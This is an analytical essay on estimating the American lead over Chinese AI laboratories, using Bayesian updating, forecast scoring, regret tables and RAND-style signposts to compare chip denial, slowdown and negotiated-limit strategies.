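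Chinese research may speed up too, after a delay. If AI greatly helps researchers once it reaches a certain level, Chinese laboratories will get that help when their own models reach that level. If the lag is seven months and the help doubles the speed of research, the gap in points would double over seven months and then stop growing. The lag would remain seven months throughout, so the tracking hypothesis would still hold.

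The lag widens only if Chinese laboratories can't get the same speed-up from equally good models. Compute and secrecy could plausibly stop them. Running thousands of AI research agents takes a great deal of compute, which China lacks, and McCandlish's refusal to publish a roadmap is meant to preserve secrecy. So far, no public index shows the lag growing, and neither does Raschka's figure of 93 days, which dates from more than a year after Anthropic's acceleration began. But public charts wouldn't yet show the newest American gains if those are still inside the laboratories.

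Policy could widen China's lag even if American research doesn't speed up. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. That difference of about seven months is much larger than the two months or so that copying seems to contribute in the later stage of training. ChinaTalk's estimate counts everything a follower gains from staying close, including efficiency improvements that American laboratories have already shown to work and training tasks that it can buy more cheaply, and export controls couldn't remove all of these gains.

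### Updating on two headlines

New results should change the probabilities of the three hypotheses, and Bayes' rule determines by how much. The analyst multiplies each hypothesis's current probability by its likelihood, which is the chance of seeing the new result if that hypothesis is true. The analyst then divides each product by the sum of all three, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

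The numbers in this example are illustrative. Tracking starts at 0.50 because it fits the record since 2024, and closing and widening start at 0.25 each. In October 2026 a Chinese model comes close to the top of a well-known index, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did when it scored 55 against the leader's 58. The probability of such a result is 0.7 if the gap is closing, 0.5 under tracking and 0.3 if the gap is widening. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching figure gives 0.25 for tracking, 0.175 for closing and 0.075 for widening. These add up to 0.5, and dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15.

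In November an American model makes a large jump, as Claude Fable 5.2 did. The likelihood of such a jump is 0.4 under tracking, 0.2 under closing and 0.6 under widening.

| | Tracking | Closing | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood of the October event | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability after October | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood of the November event | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
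| Probability after November | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The two events nearly cancel out, leaving the probability that the gap widens where it started and the probability that it closes only six percentage points lower. But someone who read only the October news would consider closing more than twice as likely as widening, while someone who read only the November news would consider widening three times as likely as closing.

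The analyst should choose the likelihoods before seeing how they affect the result. It helps to imagine 100 autumns in which the lag is steady and estimate in how many a Chinese model would come within three points of the leader. It would probably happen in quite a few, because Chinese models look closest on the day they are released, so the October event barely changes the probability of tracking.

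### One cause behind several headlines

Multiplying likelihoods works only if each event adds new information. Suppose the October model leads to three stories: a high benchmark score, a report that Moonshot trained it with surprisingly little compute, and an accusation that Moonshot distilled an American model. An analyst who applies October's likelihoods once for each story ends up with 0.40 for tracking, 0.55 for closing and 0.04 for widening, so closing becomes the most likely outcome because of a single model.

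The three stories overlap because distillation can both raise a benchmark score and reduce the compute needed to reach it. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by riding behind the leader. A Chinese laboratory that drafts successfully will therefore look good on benchmarks, efficient with compute and guilty of copying.

To avoid counting a cause twice, the analyst should ask how likely the second story is under each hypothesis once the first is known. If a report of efficient training is equally likely under all three hypotheses given a high score, the analyst has no reason to update on it. Evidence that the lead is widening can also be counted twice. METR's estimate, Anthropic's own figure of 1.7 and Kwa's calculation all rest on data from one company. One of the unreleased models that METR saw may also have been Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released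 later that month. An analyst who has already updated on the November jump should therefore update only a little more on METR's report.

### From three hypotheses to one probability

A strategy needs the probability that the lead stays above the required lead throughout the period. It is a weighted average:

P(lead lasts) = the sum, over the three hypotheses, of P(hypothesis) × P(lead stays above the requirement | hypothesis).

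The second factor needs a model of how the lead moves. A simple one has a trend of m months per year plus random movement, with a standard deviation of v months over one year. Let d be today's lead minus the required lead, and T the period in years. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which most spreadsheets include, the chance that the lead never falls to the required level is

Φ((d + mT) / (v√T)) − e^(−2md/v²) × Φ((mT − d) / (v√T)).

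For illustration, take a lead of seven months, a two-year period and a v of two months, which is a judgment based on how far the lag has moved since 2024. The trend is zero under tracking, minus three months a year under closing and plus three under widening. With the probabilities from after November, the results are:

| Required lead (months) | Tracking | Closing | Widening | Combined, whole period | Combined, end date only |
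|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 56% | over 99% | 91% | 93% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% | over 99% | 75% | 81% |
| 5 | 52% | 3% | 95% | 53% | 69% |
| 6 | 28% | 1% | 78% | 35% | 61% |

The top row is a rough check on the model. It gives a 91% chance that China never catches up, which is within the range from earlier technology races.

The difference between the last two columns grows with the required lead. If a strategy needs a six-month lead, there is a 61% chance that the United States will have that lead at the end of the two years, in late 2028, but only a 35% chance that it will have it throughout. Looking only at the first figure makes the strategy seem safer than it is. A planner who can tolerate a few weeks below the requirement should use a probability between the two.

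The results depend on the cushion, d, not on the size of the lead itself. If the true lead is four months, as the corrected public scores suggest, a strategy that needs only three has the same 35% chance. Getting the starting lead right therefore matters much more than the autumn's two events, which moved the probability from 71% to 75% for a seven-month lead and a three-month requirement.

For pacing, the calculation applies only until the slowdown begins. After that, the slowdown uses up the lead, so the pacing formula applies instead.

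### Scoring forecasts about China

People often predict when China will catch up but rarely check how the predictions turned out. Scoring old forecasts shows whose judgment to trust and whether the likelihoods above are reasonable. To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a probability, and a test for whether it came true.

Amodei made one of the best-known predictions in spring 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*, he gave companies six to 12 months to fix the flaws Mythos had found, because Chinese models "will catch up by that time". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June, Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang promised a Chinese model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. 80,000 Hours wrote in December that people expected one "within months", which is too vague to score.

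On 5 December, Tang's forecast had less than four weeks left to come true, and Amodei's had until spring 2027. Neither man said what would count as a match. Amodei was talking about finding software flaws, so his forecast should be scored with an independent hacking test, such as the British institute's simulated network attack. A Chinese model could match Mythos on a general index months before it does so on a hacking test. Anyone who plans to score these forecasts should choose the test now, before they know whom each test would favour.

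The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score,

Brier score = (p − outcome)²,

where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Amodei gave no probability, but suppose that "will" means 90%. He then gets 0.01 if a Chinese model matches Mythos in time and 0.81 if none does.

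That score means little without a comparison. The simplest alternative forecast is that the lag will stay at its average of seven months, which would put a Chinese match for Mythos in November 2026. Since Chinese laboratories have rarely needed more than a year, someone who knew only the past record might have put the chance of a match by Amodei's deadline at 85%. That person would score 0.02 if the match comes in time and 0.72 if it doesn't. A match by then would add little to Amodei's reputation as a forecaster, because almost anyone could have made the same prediction. Tang's deadline was harder to meet because it fell less than nine months after Mythos appeared.

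One forecast has already come due. In June, Dborin projected that the open-weight lag would reach zero on 3 December, but it was still about three months on that date. The lag in June was 3.4 months by yaroslavvb's count, so a forecast of no change would have missed by less than half a month. The index changed between June and December, so the comparison is rough, but the revision probably doesn't explain a difference that large.

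Some forecasts are hard to test because they are conditional. Amodei's September forecast of a wider lead within three to five years, which Global Times quotes, applies only if the country carries out his measures well. If the lead hasn't grown by 2031, he can say that Washington carried them out poorly. The forecast would be testable if he specified the measures and the size of the lead in months. Warnings are also hard to test, because they can prompt action that prevents what they predict. If tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation delay a Chinese Mythos past spring 2027, Amodei's forecast of one by then will have failed partly because officials listened to him.

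The outcome will also help distinguish the three hypotheses. A Chinese model matching Mythos on an independent hacking test by the end of 2026 would fit the tracking or closing hypothesis. If none has matched it by June 2027, the gap will have exceeded the 14-month record, and a probability well above 0.25 will be justified for the widening hypothesis.

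## Testing the strategy against a smaller lead or none

The United States will probably still have the best AI models at the end of 2028, but a planner also needs to know how a strategy would turn out if that prediction were wrong, or if the lead were much smaller than people thought. The planner can test this without forecasting by assuming a lead of a given size, working through the strategy, recording the result, and repeating the exercise for leads of other sizes.

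### Three strategies in five cases

The five cases are American leads of 18, seven and three months, parity, and a Chinese lead of three months. Eighteen months is the middle of the range Anthropic hopes for. Each strategy runs for 14 months, and Chinese laboratories work at normal American speed unless they have agreed to slow down.

- Deny chips and press ahead: American companies stay at full speed, and tighter controls add two months to the lead. That is roughly the estimated effect of ending China's rental of foreign chips.
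- Slow down within the lead: American companies believe they are seven months ahead, so they run at half speed for all 14 months. Washington adds no new controls. Amodei would add them, which would improve each result by about two months.
- Negotiate limits: both countries agree to run at half speed. Either China keeps the agreement, or it runs at full speed for six months before the United States notices and returns to full speed too.

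The pacing formula gives the lead at the end. "Safety time" is how long the slowdown delays American models, and therefore how much extra time safety researchers get.

| True lead at the start | Deny chips and press ahead | Slow down within the lead | Negotiate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US by 18 months | US 20 months ahead. No safety time, though there was room for plenty. | US 11 months ahead, 7 months of safety time. Could have slowed for much longer. | Kept: US 18 ahead, 7 months of safety time. Broken: US 15 ahead, 3 months. |
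| US by 7 months | US 9 months ahead. No safety time. | Level, 7 months of safety time. Nothing in reserve. | Kept: US 7 ahead, 7 months of safety time. Broken: US 4 ahead, 3 months. |
| US by 3 months | US 5 months ahead. No safety time. | China 4 months ahead, after overtaking in month 6. 7 months of safety time. | Kept: US 3 ahead, 7 months of safety time. Broken: level, 3 months. |
| Parity | US 2 months ahead. No safety time, and pressure to skip tests. | China 7 months ahead. 7 months of safety time. | Kept: level, 7 months of safety time. Broken: China 3 ahead, 3 months. |
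| China by 3 months | China 1 month ahead. No safety time. | China 10 months ahead. 7 months of safety time. | Kept: China 3 ahead, 7 months of safety time. Broken: China 6 ahead, 3 months. |

A wrong assumption about the lead does the least damage to the first strategy, but that strategy never provides any time for safety work, a loss that is greatest when the lead is long. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts safety plans partly by the time available. If the US government secured one to three years, that would allow a focused safety effort. With two to nine months, a leading company would have to hand safety work over to AI systems quickly, and perhaps badly.

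A long lead could also provoke a preventive war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that great powers have sometimes started such wars when they felt threatened.

Pressing ahead may also achieve less than the table suggests. According to Graylin, the US military can take over 12 months to certify a model for national security use, and it reportedly used a 20-month-old version of Claude to plan recent operations against Iran. With delays that long, a seven-month lead would give the military little more advantage than a three-month lead. The controls might not add two months either. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match American training runs, not as many as the United States has. CSIS thought China could do this when leading runs used about 100,000 chips, but expects it to become harder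 as runs grow to millions of chips by 2030.

The slowdown is much more sensitive to a mistake about the lead. If the lead is really three months, China overtakes the United States in the sixth month, and American companies carry on at half speed for another eight months. Parrack gives two reasons why this might hurt less than it seems. First, rushing also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Second, a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that speed, American companies could make up a four-month deficit in about four and a half months.

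That advantage in speed has hardly shown so far, but it might appear if Chinese laboratories took the lead and had little left to copy.

Parrack also thinks the United States could tolerate parity. It could run nine times as many AI workers as China, and if both countries used the equivalent of half of China's compute for research, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China for everything else. This advantage would be less reassuring in a contest that one slightly better hacking model could decide.

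An agreement with China does well in every case if China keeps it, so its value depends on whether China would sign and comply. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and pausing as a game between a leader and a laggard, in which each weighs the prize for winning against the harm from losing control of AI. The outcome depends on how large each player considers that harm and on the gap between them. Both may race, both may pause, both may be willing to pause if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

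The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* places Amodei's plan in the last of these situations. In the model, the trailing player stops racing when it starts to see a loss of control as more harmful, and taking away its chips doesn't change its view. The newspaper therefore criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. A two-player model can't establish how Chinese leaders would react, but sharing the data would require little sacrifice.

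Catching a cheat may take longer than six months, and in this example each further month of undetected cheating shortens the US lead by half a month. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Satellites could count the missiles that the SALT treaties limited, but a data centre training the next AI model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The talks might not even start, given how hostile the response to Amodei's proposal was in both countries.

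### Comparing the strategies by regret

No strategy is best in every row, and planners don't know which row they are in. One way to compare strategies without assigning probabilities is to calculate regret, which is how much worse a choice turned out than the best choice for that case:

regret = best score available in that case − score of the chosen strategy.

This requires a score. The illustrative one used here adds one point for each month of safety time and subtracts two points for each month that China is ahead at the end. To be cautious, the comparison below uses the broken version of the agreement. It also adds a fourth strategy, an adjustable slowdown, in which American companies run at half speed while their lead is above two months and return to full speed when it falls to two months. Regret is in brackets.

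| True lead at the start | Press ahead | Fixed slowdown | Broken agreement | Adjustable slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US by 18 months | 0 (7) | 7 (0) | 3 (4) | 7 (0) |
| US by 7 months | 0 (7) | 7 (0) | 3 (4) | 5 (2) |
| US by 3 months | 0 (3) | −1 (4) | 3 (0) | 1 (2) |
| Parity | 0 (0) | −7 (7) | −3 (3) | 0 (0) |
| China by 3 months | −2 (0) | −13 (11) | −9 (7) | −6 (4) |
| Largest regret | 7 | 11 | 7 | 4 |

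A planner who wants to avoid the worst regret would choose the adjustable slowdown. The largest regret from that policy is in the last row, where it does nothing to hold China back. If Washington added the chip controls, that regret would disappear, because in that row the policy would be the same as pressing ahead.

The ranking depends on how bad a Chinese lead is. The adjustable slowdown has the smallest worst-case regret if a month of Chinese lead weighs as much as 1 to 3.5 months of safety time. The fixed slowdown does best below that range, and pressing ahead does best above it. Much of the disagreement about pacing is probably about this weight. The New Indian Express reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", and that puts him far above 3.5. The score also doesn't count a larger American lead as a benefit, which a supporter of denial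 would object to.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Five cases are enough for a discussion but may miss a combination of circumstances that ruins the plan. Robust decision making, a method from RAND, uses a computer to try hundreds or thousands of combinations. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains that analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it fails, rather than taking the usual approach of predicting the future and choosing the best plan for it. They then change the plan and test it again.

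They used it to test the 2005 plan of a water agency in Southern California against 200 combinations of climate, costs and other conditions. They counted a case as a failure if the total cost was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in 120 cases, nearly always because there was less rain, less water soaked into the ground, and climate change had a large effect on imported water, all at once. Any one of these alone did little harm. When the analysts kept the same early investments but let the agency check its supplies every five years and respond to a shortfall, failures fell to about 30. The agency chose an adjustable plan with a few extra investments, which failed in 25 cases.

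A small version of this test for the slowdown combines the five starting leads with four Chinese speeds: 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1.2 times the normal American pace. A plan fails if China is ahead after 14 months. The fixed slowdown fails in 12 of the 20 cases, those where the starting lead is less than 14 × (Chinese speed − 0.5) months. The adjustable slowdown fails in five, and in four of those China would have been ahead even if American companies had never slowed down. These counts aren't probabilities, since nobody thinks the 20 cases are equally likely.

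The adjustable plan works this well only if American companies know how large their lead is. If they overestimate it by three months, China will already be a month ahead when the American companies return to full speed. Estimates of the lead based on the corrected public scores could be off by about two months in either direction, so a two-month reserve barely covers the error.

The method can also show that a dispute depends on one assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew federal insurance against terrorism. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 factors over thousands of runs and found that the result depended most on the likelihood of a very large attack and on how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. Both agencies had assumed that Congress would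 pay these owners nothing. At almost any other level of payment, the programme saved money. An analyst who fixes the American lead at seven months and varies everything else could make the same kind of mistake.

### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

RAND's planning method for the Army has three tools for an assumption that might fail. One is the signpost, an event named in advance that would show the assumption is failing. In the 1980s, Shell was considering a huge platform for the Troll gas field off Norway, which would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Western European countries informally limited Soviet gas to 35% of their market, but better relations with Moscow could end the limit and lower prices. Shell's planners therefore listed people whose rise would suggest that the Soviet Union was opening up, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan.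 In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser, which was a good signpost because it was clear and hard to fake.

A shaping action makes the assumption more likely to hold. The US government took one in late 2026 when it tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese customers. Anthropic expects such measures to hinder distillation too, because a laboratory needs a certain amount of compute to train on a rival model's answers.

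A hedging action prepares for the possibility that the American lead won't last. The makers of Firefox used that lead when they found and fixed bugs with Claude Mythos Preview, but the repairs will still protect users if a Chinese laboratory builds an equally good model. A whole strategy can also be a hedge. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that the country avoids disaster whoever is ahead, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly wants resilience at the centre of national AI strategy.

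To decide which actions can wait for a signpost, the planner should ask whether there will be a warning and whether it will leave enough time to act. American companies can return to full speed fairly quickly, so that decision can wait. Protecting laboratories against a foreign intelligence service takes much longer, and a theft may come without warning, so that work should start at once. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing a model, and thinks the laboratories need help to prevent that.

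### A sample set of signposts

These signposts suit an adjustable slowdown that begins in January 2027. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Signpost | Illustrative threshold | Date of check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Chinese lag over the past year, on one version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | Below 4 months, or above 10 | Each quarter from 31 March 2027 | Below 4: return to full speed. Above 10: extend the slowdown by six months. |
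| First place on a held-out test | A Chinese model leads on two of three private tests chosen in advance | Monthly until the end of 2027 | Suspend the slowdown within 30 days and give defenders early access to unreleased American models. |
| Chinese output of high-bandwidth memory | Enough for one million AI chips in 2027 | 31 March 2028 | Stop counting on the compute lead after 2029 and move money from denial to hedging. |
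| Retention of new researchers | Under 85% of Chinese-trained people who earned American AI doctorates in 2026 are still in the country | 31 December 2028 | Ease visa rules and plan for a smaller lead in the 2030s. |

The yearly average smooths out the jumps on release days but reacts slowly. If the lag suddenly fell from seven months to two, the average would take more than seven months to drop below four, and by then a half-speed slowdown would have used up over three and a half months of lead. The held-out tests should give an earlier warning, and an analyst should also watch the catch-up time.

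The memory threshold is about four times Epoch AI's forecast for 2026. Anthropic writes that China can't make this memory at scale but gives no output figure, so its statement can't serve as a signpost. Memory output changes slowly and gets little attention. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) recommends watching such indicators, including power supply and how fast the United States issues building permits, because they change years before model scores do.

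The retention threshold applies only to new graduates, because their choices change first. It is a little below the 91% retention rate that CSET found for an earlier group.

### How the tests go wrong

Revising an index can change whether a threshold has been met, even if nobody intended to move the threshold. A signpost of "a Chinese model within five points of the leader" would have triggered on the Artificial Analysis index just before its revision of 28 October 2026, but not just after it. Planners should name the index version in advance and, if that version is withdrawn, publish the result under both the old and new rules. They can catch deliberate changes by comparing the current thresholds with a copy dated before the results came in.

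Choosing an index because it suits the argument is harder to detect. Graylin writes that the gap has narrowed to two or three months, and cites an April 2026 ranking in which four of the six most-used models were Chinese. He attributes their popularity largely to low prices. The ranking is good evidence for his view that adoption matters, but weak evidence of who has the best model. A reader can check the result on a second index, and check whether the author cited the first one when it was less favourable.

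Much of the evidence comes from people with an interest in the answer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that when Amodei proposed rules for the AI race, his company was winning it and was about to sell shares based on a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and an interested party can still be right. Evidence from such a party is most useful when it goes against the party's own interest. Anthropic campaigns for chip controls, so its disclosure that most of its 2026 models took relatively little compute to train deserves more trust than its general claims about the importance of chips.

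Sometimes people oppose slowing down because they fear China, whatever the size of the US lead. Kumari reports that Trump refused to slow down because the United States was ahead. The people Qian met wanted to put off slowing down because it wasn't far enough ahead. If both arguments are accepted, no lead, large or small, could justify slowing down. Qian also finds that when benchmarks show China behind, people point to its advantages in other areas, such as data. But Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so laboratories in both countries train largely on the same Western internet. This failure can be exposed by asking people, before the next measurement, what size of lead would change their minds.

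Dismissing real Chinese gains is just as much a mistake. According to JPMorganChase, the fallacy that China can imitate but not innovate gave some American policymakers and companies a false sense of security. In September 2026, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that pacing need not endanger Western dominance because China was "too far behind". That same month, Mozilla put open-weight models only 4.4 months behind. An analyst who makes this mistake usually has an explanation for every good Chinese result, such as copying or training on the test, but never looks for reasons a score might be too low, such as badly configured hosting. JPMorganChase may overcorrect when it says the gap is narrower than benchmarks suggest, since private tests have shown a wider one.

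### A checklist for someone else's test

- Does it say what the lead is in, how many months it is, and how long it has to last?
- Did the author choose the index, its version, the thresholds and the dates before seeing the results?
- Is the answer similar on a second scale, including a held-out test?
- Does it try the strategy with a smaller lead, with none, and with China ahead, and give the cost each time?
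- Does any of the evidence come from people who gain nothing from the answer?
- Which result would persuade the author to speed up, and which to slow down?
- Does each signpost lead to a decision, and does somebody have the power to make it?
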